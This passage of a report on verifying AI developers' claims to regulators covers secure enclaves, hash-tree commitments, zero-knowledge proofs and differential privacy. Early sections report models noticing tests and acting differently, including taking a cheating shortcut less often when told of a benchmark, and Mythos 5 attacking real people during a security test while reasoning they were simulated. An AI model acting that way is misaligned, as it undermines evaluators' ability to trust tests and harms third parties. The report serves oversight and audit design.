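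A model with the right weights can still behave differently in an enclave, sometimes just because it has different tools and inputs. A chatbot's customers may give it web access, long documents and weeks of earlier conversation. An enclave that must not leak data cannot let the model browse freely, so an evaluator has to build an imitation of the web that may not be very convincing.

Recent models often notice when they are being tested. They say that an interaction looks like a test, guess at its purpose and occasionally change their behaviour in response, as Hsu and Arnesen note in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (2026). More broadly, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that several of the properties that help people catch a misbehaving model are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence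 & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute had expected.

A model that suspects a test may still act as it would have anyway. Anthropic tried to separate suspicion from its effects by examining the internal states of its model Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of its automated audits, Anthropic found signs that the model had treated the situation as a test and that this had affected a real choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic says almost nothing about how much the behaviour changed, or in which direction.

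Telling a model that it is being tested can change its behaviour a lot. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, LessWrong writer peralice (2026) gave two Anthropic models a task with a tempting way to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a sentence saying that the task was "part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour". The same sentence lowered the older Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. The result comes from a couple of days' work on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

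Hsu and Arnesen, who work at OpenAI, compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations from real use, and found a gap in the opposite direction, with all six doing worse in the tests. In each long task, an agent came across a warning, a restriction or some other obstacle. Telling the agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose made a large one, and a false description of the purpose moved the results the opposite way from a true one.

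These findings may be easier to reconcile than they look. peralice told the model both that there was a benchmark and what it measured, so the added sentence may have worked mainly by revealing the purpose. If so, a regulator should worry less about whether a model can detect that it is being tested and more about whether it can infer what the evaluator wants to see, which is fairly easy when a thousand prompts are all requests for forbidden help.

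Bad behaviour in a test is still worth taking seriously. During one of UK AISI's own security tests in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. They advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

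In the invented case, 20 forbidden replies out of 1,000 would be good evidence that the model gives forbidden help. They would be weaker evidence that it does so in 2% of flagged conversations, because the developer could cite OpenAI's finding and argue that models do worse in tests. Two forbidden replies would only weakly support the developer's figure of 40, since the model might have detected the test and behaved better than usual.

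Evaluators might learn more by looking inside the model. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) argue in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* that when a model's behaviour varies with the setting, inspecting its internal activity can reveal harmful abilities that its replies do not show. This method is promising but far from reliable. In the experiments by Goyal and colleagues, auditors with full access were good at detecting the kind of lie they had trained on but much worse at detecting other kinds.

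An enclave can at least allow such access without exposing the weights. Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, tried it on GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, using eight Nvidia chips. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) reports that the protection added about 7% to the running time in ordinary use and at least 33% with the inspection tools attached. McCann-Sayles and Verma work for Tinfoil, the company that supplied the enclave. The extra time comes from encrypting traffic between the main processor and the graphics chips. Normally the processor sends one instruction per token, which replays a recorded sequence of calculations. To copy out the model's internal activity, the tools have to switch off the recording, so the processor sends hundreds of separate instructions per token. McCann-Sayles and Verma think better software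 could keep most of the recording in place.

The regulator could also make the test look real by using real conversations. The developer would load the 20,000 flagged conversations into the enclave, the model would answer the users' messages again, and the regulator's program would grade the new replies without showing anyone the text. The messages would contain few signs of a test because people had written them for their own purposes, and the regulator would not have to guess what flagged conversations look like. But the developer would still choose which conversations to load, so the input problem would remain.

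## Fixing the records before the question is asked

Attestation and secure enclaves protect a calculation once the data have gone in, but they do not show whether someone altered the data beforehand. If an employee in the invented case deletes 360 of the 400 bad conversations the evening before the count, the regulator's own program will correctly return 40, however good the hardware is.

A partial remedy is to make the developer fix its records before it knows what the regulator will ask. The developer can do this by publishing a commitment, a hash that binds it to a set of records without revealing them. If the commitment is a single hash of the whole archive, which is the simplest kind, the developer can't prove anything about one conversation without handing over the entire archive so that the regulator can recompute the hash. A hash tree, also called a Merkle tree, avoids this.

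### A hash tree over four records

Real hashes are too long to work out on paper, so this toy version uses two-digit numbers. Four conversations have the hashes 12, 45, 30 and 81. To combine two neighbours, multiply the left one by 7 and the right one by 3, add the results and keep the last two digits:

- First pair: 7 × 12 + 3 × 45 = 219, which gives 19.
- Second pair: 7 × 30 + 3 × 81 = 453, which gives 53.
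- Top: 7 × 19 + 3 × 53 = 292, which gives 92.

The developer deposits the top hash, 92, with the regulator. Months later, the regulator wants proof that the third conversation was among the four. The developer hands over that conversation, the hash of the fourth conversation (81), and the hash of the first pair (19). The regulator hashes the third conversation to get 30, combines 30 with 81 to get 53, and combines 19 with 53 to get 92, which matches the deposit. If the developer had edited the conversation so that its hash was 31, the regulator would have got 13 instead of 92.

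Anyone can cheat the toy formula by finding other numbers that lead to 92, but doing the same with SHA-256 is not feasible. The regulator also learns nothing about the other three conversations, provided the developer adds a long random number to each record before hashing it, which stops anyone from guessing short records from their hashes.

Each extra level of the tree doubles the number of records it can hold but adds only one hash to the proof. A developer with 10 million conversations a quarter logs about 110,000 a day, and 17 hashes can prove that one of them belongs to that day's tree. *Right to History* (2026) cites earlier research in which a log of 80 million events needed only 3 kilobytes of proof.

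### Depositing the hash in time

Suppose the developer deposits a top hash every midnight. Each record contains the text of a conversation, the time, the model version and whether the misuse filter flagged it. After the quarter, the regulator's counting program rebuilds the 91 daily trees from the logs it receives, and stops if any top hash differs from the one deposited. The program would now detect the employee's deletion. The developer also could not run the program on several selections of logs and report the lowest count.

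A deposit made after the question proves very little, because the developer could delete the conversations first and build the tree from the rest. Lim and Yong (2026), in *Seal, Then Sample*, measured how easily a cheat can exploit bad timing when a checker examines only random parts of a calculation. If the cheat can work out, before the commitment is final, which parts the checker will pick, it can keep altering the commitment until the selection misses the false part. Each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds on a laptop. For the same reason, when an inspector does a spot audit by opening a random few of the committed records, someone must accept exactly one commitment before anyone draws the sample.

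The developer could still delete bad conversations before midnight. It would have to guess what the regulator will ask, but a question about forbidden help is not hard to foresee. It would also have to delete conversations every day, which more employees would probably notice than a single evening's deletion. Hourly deposits would give it less time to delete them.

Lawful deletion also makes it easier for a dishonest developer to hide tampering. When a user erases a chat, the developer can delete the text and keep its hash, so the tree can still be verified. If users erase one conversation in a thousand, the text of 10,000 will be missing at the end of the quarter, and another 360 will be hard to notice. Keeping the filter's flag after the text is deleted would help. At the ordinary rate, only about 20 of the 20,000 flagged conversations would be missing, but the employee's deletion would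 raise that to 380. The developer could still argue that people who get forbidden help are especially keen to erase the evidence.

### One set of books

A developer might also keep two trees and deposit the top hash of one with the regulator while showing the other to a court. Publishing every deposit in a public log makes this much harder. Certificate Transparency successfully uses public logs for the certificates that prove websites' identity to browsers. Issuers enter the certificates in the logs so that anyone can look for false ones. The logs are hash trees that only grow. A log's operator can prove that today's tree still contains yesterday's, using a short list of hashes much like the one for the third conversation.

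These consistency proofs cannot by themselves guarantee that a log has not split in two, although *Right to History* says they do. A dishonest operator could maintain two trees, each consistent with its own earlier versions, and show them to different people, who would discover the split only if they compared top hashes. Two regulators could make this comparison by exchanging 64 characters a day.

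### Proving an answer without showing the records

A commitment fixes the records, but the regulator still needs a reliable count of them. A regulator that does not trust the hardware can ask for a zero-knowledge proof, a file that shows that an answer follows from the committed data and reveals nothing else about the data.

To prove a count of 400, the developer first sets out the calculation as a long table. Each conversation has a row with a mark *b*, which is 1 if the conversation contains forbidden help and 0 if not, and a running total. In a correct table, every mark satisfies *b* × (*b* − 1) = 0, which is true only of 0 and 1. Each total equals the previous total plus the row's mark, and the last total is 400. Further rows show that the marks follow from the text and that the text matches the deposited hash.

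Software then turns each column into a polynomial, a formula such as 3*x*² + 5*x* + 2, that passes through all the column's entries. It combines the equations into one that holds everywhere only if every row is correct. The developer commits to the polynomials, and only then learns a random value of *x* at which the equation must hold. Two different polynomials of degree *d* agree at most at *d* points. A false table with a million rows might therefore pass at a few million values of *x*, but some systems draw from about 10⁷⁶ values. The software mixes random numbers into the polynomials so that no one can learn anything about the records from the values it reveals.

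In practice, the software derives *x* by hashing the commitment, so the regulator doesn't have to take part and anyone can check the proof years later. The same technique can prove that a developer honestly drew the random noise in a privacy-protected statistic.

### An audit of a hidden model

*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) presents ZkAudit, a two-stage system that uses such proofs to answer questions about a secret model and its secret training data.

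In the first stage, the developer hashes every training example and publishes the hashes. A public source of random numbers sets the order of the examples in training, because a developer who chose the order could use it to plant hidden behaviour in the model. The developer then proves that it carried out each training step correctly, and publishes a hash of the final weights. In the second stage, an auditor sends a function of the data and weights. The developer runs it and returns the result with a proof. The proof includes hashing the weights again, to show that they are the ones from the first stage.

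The team tried this on several questions. To check for copying, they spent $108 proving that each of 1,020 training images of flowers was dissimilar to a copyright holder's image. They also tested whether a film recommender was suppressing a particular film. Establishing the film's rank to within 5 percentage points cost $0.42, and narrowing that to within 1 point cost $10.59. A study of how the recommendations would change under different conditions cost $8,456, because the developer had to train the model twice and prove both runs.

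A proof of training takes far longer to produce than to check. For an image classifier, proving one training step on a single image took 47 to 328 seconds, depending on the precision, and checking the proof took a hundredth of a second. These proofs work with whole numbers, so the training software must round, which reduced accuracy by 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points on three sets of images. The models were tiny compared with a chatbot. The proofs reveal a model's architecture, though not its weights.

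Waiwitlikhit and colleagues acknowledge that using ZkAudit to audit Twitter's recommendations would require separate evidence that the input data were valid. If Twitter had committed to an incomplete set of posts, the proof would still be correct, but only about that set.

### What a proof costs now

Engineers have since extended these proofs from image classifiers to large language models. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) presented a framework designed to support the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) found that an older system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds to prove one run of a 7-billion-parameter model.

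In November, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, a much faster system, and suggested that such proofs could help verify compliance with limits on the pace of AI development. Solberg's *Sable* (2026) presented another system the same month. The table compares both systems with the largest run by Lim and Yong, who prove only part of each calculation. The FlashProve figures come from Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) and from Solberg's comparison.

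| | FlashProve | Sable | Lim and Yong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 400 billion, about 17 billion used per token | 32 billion | 70 billion |
| Length of text | 1,024 tokens | 4,096 tokens | At most 8 tokens |
| What the proof covers | By default, the one token that follows the text | The whole reply | 5 of 163 parts of the calculation |
| Proving time | About 9 seconds, in batches | 92.5 seconds | 1,259 seconds |
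| Checking time | 17 seconds | 19 seconds | 46 seconds |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No | No |

Lim and Yong's method proves so few parts of the calculation that it would catch a single false part in the middle less than 2% of the time. Sable proves the whole calculation, but its proofs leak a little information about the weights. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would expose a secret model's weights, so a developer in the invented case could prove one reply for each flagged conversation before that happened.

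According to Pogorelec, FlashProve needs about 72 times as much chip time as serving the same model normally, and 94 times at the heaviest load tested. Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as its own software for running the model. The two ratios use different baselines, so they do not show that Sable is more efficient. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) found that the slowdowns reported for published systems ranged from 10 to 1,000 times.

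The computing time would be manageable for the invented count. Suppose each of the 20,000 flagged conversations is about 1,000 tokens long, and a language model the size of the one in the FlashProve test judges whether it contains forbidden help. At FlashProve's speed, one graphics chip would need about 52 hours to prove all the judgements, or about three years to cover all 10 million conversations. But FlashProve hides the weights from someone who already knows the text, whereas here the conversations must stay hidden, so engineers would have to adapt it and the actual time might be quite different.

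Another problem, raised by Song (2026) in *FlashProve-Next*, is that these systems' proofs cover a whole-number stand-in for the model instead of the one customers use. In one test, Sable's stand-in chose the same next token as the original at only 86.3% of positions, although its stand-ins for two other models scored close to the originals on school-style exam questions. The proof would apply to the public product only if the developer served the stand-in to the public. Song proposes checking random samples of the calculation that the public service performed. By default, this allows a provider to skip just under half the work on every reply, and reducing that tolerance to a tenth means a proof takes about 6.6 times the resources.

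### Proofs compared with enclaves

For a regulator, the main advantage of a proof is that it does not depend on a chip's secret key. The developer can compute the proof in private on its own machine and still cannot forge it by opening up the hardware. An enclave adds much less overhead, measured at a few percent on recent chips with careful configuration.

Proofs still require some trust in software. The FlashProve team verified its protocol with Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, but Pogorelec reports that the team does not promise that its paper, its Lean version and its running code match. Some systems also depend on a setup that uses secret numbers, and anyone who kept those numbers could forge proofs. ZkAudit relied on a public setup with more than 75 participants, which is secure if at least one of them was honest. Lim and Yong generated their own numbers, which was fine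 for measuring performance but would not be safe in a real audit.

A regulator could sensibly accept enclaves for routine counts and save proofs for disputed answers, especially when the developer owns the machine.

### What went into training

Commitments can do more for questions about training data than for questions about logs, because a model's weights depend on the data that produced them. Suppose a developer trains on pirated books and leaves them out of its committed list. It could not then prove that the listed data produced its weights, because training without the books would have given different weights. Deleting conversation logs doesn't change the weights, so this kind of proof would not reveal the deletion. If training began from an existing model, as ZkAudit allows, even a complete training proof does not cover the data behind that model.

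Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, looked for methods efficient enough to use with ordinary large-scale training. They use the term "Proof-of-Training-Data" for any procedure that lets a developer convince a verifier of what data produced a model. One of their methods requires the developer to commit in advance to the random seed, the number that determines the random choices in training, so that it cannot search for a convenient seed afterwards. Another tests whether a given example was in the training data by checking for temporary overfitting, in which a model predicts an example unusually well for a while after training on it.

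In experiments, Choi and colleagues caught a wide variety of attacks, including every known attack on an earlier approach called proof-of-learning. The memorisation test could help a publisher check whether a model was trained on its own books. It is less useful to a regulator that does not know which undisclosed items to look for. A regulator that can only ask questions would also lack the saved copies of the model that show the temporary effect.

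Later research has not made full training proofs practical for large models. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, call them "prohibitively expensive" at the scale of modern language models. *ReplayAudit* (2026) cites a system that needs 122 to 249 seconds per step to prove even a light form of fine-tuning, so a thousand steps would take about one and a half to three days. *ReplayAudit* uses a method that needs less computation, in which the company training the model seals its records and a checker repeats selected parts.

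In the method of Liang and colleagues, the developer commits to the finished weights, the auditor then chooses test texts, and the developer proves how the model responds, without having to prove how it was trained. For a model with 13 billion parameters, proving the operations the paper covered took 131 seconds, regardless of how long training had lasted. The developer cannot adjust the weights after seeing the test, but the proof does not show what data the model was trained on.

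### Conversations that nobody logged

A commitment cannot reveal that the developer never saved a conversation. No deposited hash depends on the missing record, so every tree will still pass the check run by the regulator's program.

This can happen by accident. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, tested software that decides whether an AI agent may take an action, such as issuing a refund. The software records each decision in a hash chain, in which every entry includes the hash of the one before. When Shaw set the database to confirm entries before saving them to disk, crashes erased the records of seven decisions that had already reached the client. The chains still passed every check because they had lost only their newest entries. Shaw found the missing entries by comparing the chains with the client's list of decisions.

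A developer can prevent accidental gaps in its records by saving each record before sending the answer, and refusing to answer if the save fails. Shaw tested this rule with 13 kinds of fault and about 156,000 requests, and no decision that reached a client was missing from the record. On a laptop, one customer's chain could handle about 58 decisions per second. The invented developer's 10 million conversations average 1.3 per second, so one chain could probably keep up, though a real developer with far more traffic would need many. But the rule covers only requests that pass through the recording software, so a developer could hide conversations by routing them around it.

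### Counting from outside

Someone other than the developer therefore has to know how many conversations there were. For business customers, who usually pay by the token, billing totals are the most precise source. If the developer drops 20 conversations from one customer's logs, the remaining logs will contain fewer tokens than the customer paid for. To hide this, the developer would have to charge the customer less or falsify figures that its accountants also check. Bills help little with the developer's own chat app, where subscribers pay a flat fee and free users pay nothing. A developer could also replace each deleted log with an invented, harmless one of the same length without changing the totals.

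Cloud usage records show how many hours the developer's rented chips ran. They could reveal that a whole product is missing from the logs, but probably not the 360 deleted conversations, which are only 0.0036% of the total. Even a good estimate based on chip hours could be off by 1%, or 100,000 conversations. The records are also not independent if the developer owns the cloud. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) raises this problem with Amazon's CloudTrail service, which uses hashes to protect customers' logs but requires customers to trust Amazon.

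A network meter on a data centre's connections could count encrypted messages without reading them. It might reveal a busy server that has no logs, which would not show up in bills for a flat subscription. It would be poor at finding a few hundred missing conversations, because one conversation may involve dozens of messages, and failed connections and the developer's own tests add to the count. The regulator would have to ask the developer to explain the difference between the count and the logs.

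None of these counters can identify a particular missing conversation, but the user's device can. In Certificate Transparency, as Shaw explains, a log issues a signed promise to include a new certificate within a set time, and auditors can later check whether it did. A chatbot could send a similar receipt with the hash of each conversation. The next day, the user's app would request the 17 hashes that link the conversation to the public deposit. An invented conversation put in its place would fail this check because its hash would be different.

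If apps checked a random 1% of conversations, the chance of catching at least one of the 360 deletions would be about 97%. If they checked 0.1%, it would fall to 30%. People who asked a chatbot for forbidden help are unlikely to complain that their conversation is missing from the records, so the app would have to check automatically and report failures without revealing the text.

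## Differential privacy: noise that protects people and can hide errors

Hash trees and zero-knowledge proofs keep the text of conversations secret, but the answer itself can still expose someone. Suppose the regulator in the invented case asks how many flagged conversations contained forbidden help, then asks again with one customer's account left out. If the answers are 400 and 399, the regulator has learned that this customer received forbidden help in one flagged conversation. The developer could cite this risk as a legitimate reason to refuse narrow questions.

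Differential privacy deals with this risk by setting a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can change a published answer. The data holder meets the limit by adding random noise.

### How the noise works

Take a set of records *D* and a second set *D′* that differs from it in one record. *M* is the procedure that turns records into an answer, including the noise, and *S* is any group of possible answers, such as "40 or less". The procedure is differentially private if, for every such pair of sets and every *S*,

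Pr[*M*(*D*) is in *S*] ≤ exp(ε) × Pr[*M*(*D′*) is in *S*].

Pr stands for probability, ε (epsilon) is the privacy loss, and exp(ε) is 2.718… raised to the power ε. When ε is 0.1, exp(ε) is about 1.105, so adding or removing one record can make any result at most about 10.5% more likely. Someone who reads the answer therefore learns very little about whether a particular record was included.

The usual method for counts is the Laplace mechanism. The scale of its noise is the sensitivity, which is the most that one record can change the true answer, divided by ε. One conversation can change a count of conversations by 1, so the sensitivity is 1 and the scale is 1 / 0.1 = 10.

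Narayan, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Verifiable Differential Privacy*, describe a simple way to draw the noise. The software picks a random number *u* between 0 and 1, multiplies the scale by −ln(*u*), where ln is the natural logarithm, and uses one more random bit to decide whether to add or subtract the result. If *u* is 0.5 and the scale is 10, the noise is about 7, so a true count of 400 becomes 393 or 407. Values of *u* very close to zero give large noise, but they are rare. The chance that the noise lowers an answer by *t* or more is

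½ × exp(−*t* / scale),

where the half is the chance that the software subtracts.

### A private answer can still be false

A program that ignored the logs and always printed 40 would satisfy the inequality perfectly, because nobody's conversations could affect its output. Burnat and Davidson (2026) accept this objection in *Differentially Private Auditing Under Strategic Response*. Their method for designing audits therefore requires the regulator or a trusted service to fix the procedure and either run it or verifiably enforce it. A developer that controlled the procedure could truthfully say that all its answers were differentially private even if every one were a lie. Because the inequality only protects the people in the data, the regulator needs separate evidence that the answers are honest.

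Differential privacy is still useful to the regulator because it removes one reason for refusing a question. A developer can hardly argue that a count exposes its users if the noise already hides each of them, although it might object that the count reveals a trade secret. Using differential privacy in AI audits remains a proposal. Burnat and Davidson cite the 2020 US census, which divided a fixed privacy allowance among its statistics, but they stress that this is not evidence that anyone audits AI this way.

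The noise also weakens some of the regulator's other checks. The regulator could no longer test a count against a single case it knew about, such as its own conversation in Malta, because noise with a scale of 10 would usually fall between −30 and 30. Tables would no longer add up either. If the developer added separate noise to each of 13 weekly counts, their sum would typically differ from the published total by about 50. A gap of 360 would still stand out, but smaller errors could be mistaken for noise.

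### Protecting a conversation or a person

The noise would have to lower the answer by 360 to turn 400 into 40. If ε is 0.1 and the developer protects one conversation at a time, the chance of this is ½ × exp(−360 / 10), or about 1 in 10¹⁶, so the regulator could safely rule out noise as the explanation.

But people often have more than one conversation, and privacy losses add up. If someone has 50 conversations in the count, a loss of 0.1 for each adds up to 5. Some answers could then be up to exp(5), or about 148, times more likely with that person's data than without it, which is weak protection.

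To apply an ε of 0.1 to all of a person's conversations together, the developer would have to count at most 50 conversations per person and set the sensitivity to 50. The noise scale would then be 50 / 0.1 = 500, and noise alone would have a ½ × exp(−360 / 500), or about 24%, chance of lowering 400 to 40 or less. A developer that had lied could plausibly blame the noise. An honest answer would not help the regulator much either, because a published figure of 40 would be only about twice as likely if the true count were 40 as if it were 400.

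The regulator can avoid most of this by asking how many *people* received forbidden help at least once. One person can change that answer by at most 1, so the scale goes back to 10 even though the noise protects everything the person did. If the 400 conversations belonged to 250 people, the published answer would be within 30 of 250 about 95% of the time. But someone who got forbidden help 50 times would count only once. As a compromise, the regulator could ask for a count of up to two conversations per person, with a scale of 20.

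### Spending the privacy budget

A regulator could also ask the same question repeatedly. If the developer drew new noise each time, the errors would tend to cancel out. With a scale of 500, a single answer typically misses the true count by about 700, but the average of 100 answers would miss by about 70. But the total privacy loss would rise from 0.1 to 10, and exp(10) is about 22,000, so users would have almost no guaranteed protection left.

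For this reason, data holders set a privacy budget, the total privacy loss allowed over all questions. They subtract the ε of each answer and stop when nothing is left. Suppose the budget is 1 and the developer protects whole people, each with up to 50 conversations. The regulator could spend the budget in several ways:

| Questions asked | Noise scale | Chance that noise alone turns 400 into 40 or less |
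|---|---|---|
| One, with ε = 0.1, saving the rest | 500 | About 1 in 4 |
| The same one ten times, with ε = 0.1 each, then averaged | 500 per answer | About 1 in 19 |
| One, with ε = 1 | 50 | About 1 in 2,700 |

The last two options use the whole budget, but one precise answer is far better evidence than ten vague ones. A regulator that expects one figure to be crucial should therefore decide whether to use either option before it asks any questions.

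The developer should not control the privacy budget. It could set ε so small that the noise made every answer useless, or let the regulator use up the budget on trivial questions before asking one the developer would rather not answer. It could also make the same noise look more protective by stating ε per conversation instead of per person. Noise with a scale of 500 gives an ε of 0.1 for a person with 50 conversations, but only 0.002 for a single conversation. *Differential Privacy Meets Invariant Statistics* (2025) warns that data holders can lower the advertised privacy loss in such ways without adding any noise, and that conflicts of interest are common when companies use differential privacy.

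Regulators have the opposite temptation, since they would get better answers by giving up more of other people's privacy. It would be sensible for a data protection authority to set the total privacy budget before the first question and for the AI regulator to divide it among its questions. Similarly, in Burnat and Davidson's model, the total is fixed in advance and the auditor decides how to allocate it.

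How the auditor divides the budget can affect what the developer does. In one of Burnat and Davidson's examples, three kinds of harm start at the same level, but the first matters three times as much to the public as each of the others. If the auditor splits its budget and its capacity for follow-up investigations equally, the developer reduces each harm to about 84% of its original level. If the auditor spends 80% of the budget and 60% of its follow-up capacity on the first harm, the developer reduces that one to 69% and the other two only to 95%. Total harm, weighted by importance, is 4.19 with the equal split and 3.97 with the unequal one, compared with 5 if the developer does nothing. These numbers come from assumed formulas for effort and harm, and the developer in the model knows the split in advance.

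Some answers need no noise. A total of 400 among 10 million conversations exposes almost nobody if it goes only to officials who must keep it secret. The regulator could reasonably demand the exact figure and use noise only for narrow questions and published figures.

### Proving that the noise is honest

A developer can lie about the noise as well as the count. Narayan and colleagues imagine a researcher who counts 47 cancer patients, wants to report 150, and claims to have drawn noise of +103. Laplace noise can take any value, so nobody can prove from the published figure that the claim is false, even if it is very unlikely. Noise of +103 or more would occur about once in 60,000 draws at a scale of 10, but would be quite ordinary at a scale of 500.

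A developer could also keep drawing noise until it liked the answer. In the invented case, with a scale of 500, it would need about four attempts on average to get 40 or less. Another paper called *Verifiable Differential Privacy* (Biswas and Cormode, 2022) describes the noise as a potential "perfect alibi", because the developer cannot reveal it without revealing the exact count.

Narayan and colleagues' system, VerDP, prevents the analyst who publishes a result from choosing its noise. A separate curator, who holds the data, commits to the records and to a random seed, which software uses to calculate the noise. The analyst then publishes the noisy result with a zero-knowledge proof that the count came from those records and the noise from that seed. Readers never see the seed, because they could use it to subtract the noise.

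Producing these proofs was slow in 2015. Proving a table of counts for 63,488 records took 32 rented machines just under two hours and cost $128, although one machine could check the proof in about a second. Narayan and colleagues projected that the same number of machines could prove a simpler count over 524,000 records in about 230 minutes. At that rate, a proof covering the invented developer's 10 million logs would take about three days.

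The bigger problem for a regulator is that VerDP needs a curator with no stake in the result, such as a census bureau. An AI developer both holds the data and publishes the answer. If it also chose the seed, it could try several and commit to one that gave a low figure.

Biswas and Cormode's method also works when one organisation holds all the data. The noise is the number of heads in a long series of coin tosses minus the expected number, which is half the tosses. For each toss, the developer secretly chooses 0 or 1 and commits to its choice. The developer and the regulator then generate a public random bit together. The developer switches its secret bit if the public bit is 1 and keeps it otherwise. A final value of 1 counts as heads.

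Suppose the developer's secret bits are 1, 0, 0, 1 and the public bits are 1, 1, 0, 0. The results are 0, 1, 0, 1, which is two heads, the expected number, so the noise is zero. The developer could not steer the result because it had committed to its bits before the public ones existed. The regulator cannot work out the noise because it never sees the secret bits. The method uses commitments that anyone can combine into a commitment to the sum, so the regulator can check the published total without opening any single bit or record.

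The public bits could also come from a source that neither side controls. *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (2025) discusses using a beacon run by NIST, the US standards agency. The beacon publishes 512 random bits every minute. Mixing in bits from other sources would keep the result random as long as one source was truly random.

With a million records and 262,144 tosses, Biswas and Cormode's computations took about 19 seconds in total. The number of tosses grows with 1/ε², so halving ε means the proof needs about four times as much computation. The coin method also adds more noise than the Laplace mechanism and meets a slightly looser limit, with a small allowance δ (delta) added to the right-hand side of the inequality. For an ε of 0.1 and a δ of about 0.001, their formula requires about 76,000 tosses to protect one conversation. The noise would typically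 be about 140, compared with 14 for the Laplace mechanism. The chance of honest noise lowering 400 to 40 or less would rise from 1 in 10¹⁶ to about 1 in 200.

Later methods have reduced both problems. *VDDP* (Sun and He, 2025) introduced a way to prove that noise was drawn correctly from a whole-number version of the Laplace distribution. Its proofs were up to 400,000 times faster to produce than those of the coin method, with only 10% to 20% of the error. *Noisette* (Pang, Garg and colleagues, 2026) extended such proofs to many other kinds of noise and reports a further improvement of orders of magnitude over earlier work. A regulator's counting program could also draw the noise on an attested machine, provided the developer could not rerun it to get a more favorable draw.

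Even if the developer generates the noise honestly, a bug in the program can weaken the privacy protection. The privacy blog *Ted is writing things* notes that bugs often occur in the code around the noise, for example when a program calculates the sensitivity before limiting extreme values. If the developer's program did not cap each person at 50 conversations, a proof could confirm that the program ran correctly even though some users had less protection than the developer promised. The proof also cannot reveal records that the developer left out of its commitment.

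### Half of Facebook's American users

Facebook made an error of this kind in data it gave to academics. In February 2020, it released one of the largest social science data sets ever built, through the research consortium Social Science One. The data set contained more than 10 trillion numbers about 38 million web links, according to the consortium's announcement, reproduced in *Unprecedented Facebook URLs Dataset Now Available For Academic Research* (Price, 2020). Researchers could see how many times users had viewed, clicked or shared each link, broken down by country, age, gender and, in the US, political leaning.

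Messing, DeGregorio and colleagues (2020), in *Facebook Privacy-Protected Full URLs Data Set*, call the protection "action-level differential privacy". It covered single actions, such as one click, much as the invented developer might protect one conversation instead of one person. Facebook added noise drawn from a bell curve centred on zero, with a different spread for each type of action (*Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook*, 2024). It also removed text matching common patterns of email addresses and phone numbers from the links (*Guidelines for Implementing and Auditing Differentially Private Systems*, 2020).

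The data should have covered all of Facebook's users, but for the US they included only the half or so who had engaged with enough political pages to make their leanings clear (Alba 2021, *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers*). Facebook said the figures for other countries did not appear to be affected. The missing Americans accounted for more than half of the engagement, according to *Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook*.

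Fabio Giglietto, a social media researcher at the University of Urbino, discovered the error. He compared the research data with Facebook's "Widely Viewed Content Report", published in August 2021 on the most popular material on the site, and found that the two did not match, according to Engadget. Facebook admitted the mistake on 10 September and apologised on a call with 47 people. Bailey, Gregersen and Roesner had to add a note to *Interactions with Potential Mis/Disinformation URLs Among U.S. Users on Facebook, 2017-2019* saying that its published results described only half of American users.

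The error had made Facebook look worse. Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2021) had estimated from the original data that fake news received 10% of the clicks in December 2018. In an addendum (2022), they used the corrected data and lowered the estimate to 7%. Facebook had little reason to make this error on purpose, just as TikTok had little reason to undercount its parental controls.

None of these accounts attributes the delay in discovering the missing users to the noise. Noise centred on zero raises some figures and lowers others, so it mostly cancels out over thousands of links and could not remove half of the activity from the total. Facebook had also documented how much noise it added. *Uncovering the structure of the French media ecosystem* (2021), which used the data before anyone knew of the error, judged the noise low enough for reliable estimates of how popular news sources were.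 The noise probably had the least effect on the most popular links, which Facebook's public report covered. A later study, described in NJIT's *Most Facebook News Links Are Unread by Users Sharing Them, Study Finds*, found that the noise mattered less for links with more than 2,395 shares.

Noise could have misled researchers studying subtler patterns. Facebook's *URL Shares FAQ* warns that ignoring noise can exaggerate an effect or even reverse its direction, so someone who found an odd result might have blamed the noise and looked no further. Allen and colleagues did have a clue, because two other methods had given them 7% for fake news where Facebook's data gave 10%, but they wondered whether the gap came from differences between the data sets, such as mobile and desktop use.

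Privacy may have delayed the discovery in another way, because researchers received only totals for each link and could not look through individual records for missing people. It seems to have mattered more that they had nothing to compare the totals with. The data had been available for 18 months when Facebook's public report appeared. *What content is popular on Facebook?* (Zuckerman, 2021) examined that report on 18 August, and Facebook admitted the error just over three weeks later.

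## Spot audits: opening a random few of the records

A spot audit is an unannounced inspection of a small random sample of the records behind a total. Reading a few records can reveal obvious errors that the total doesn't show. In the invented case, an auditor might open 165 of the 20,000 flagged conversations and check whether the developer counted each one correctly.

### Looking without taking

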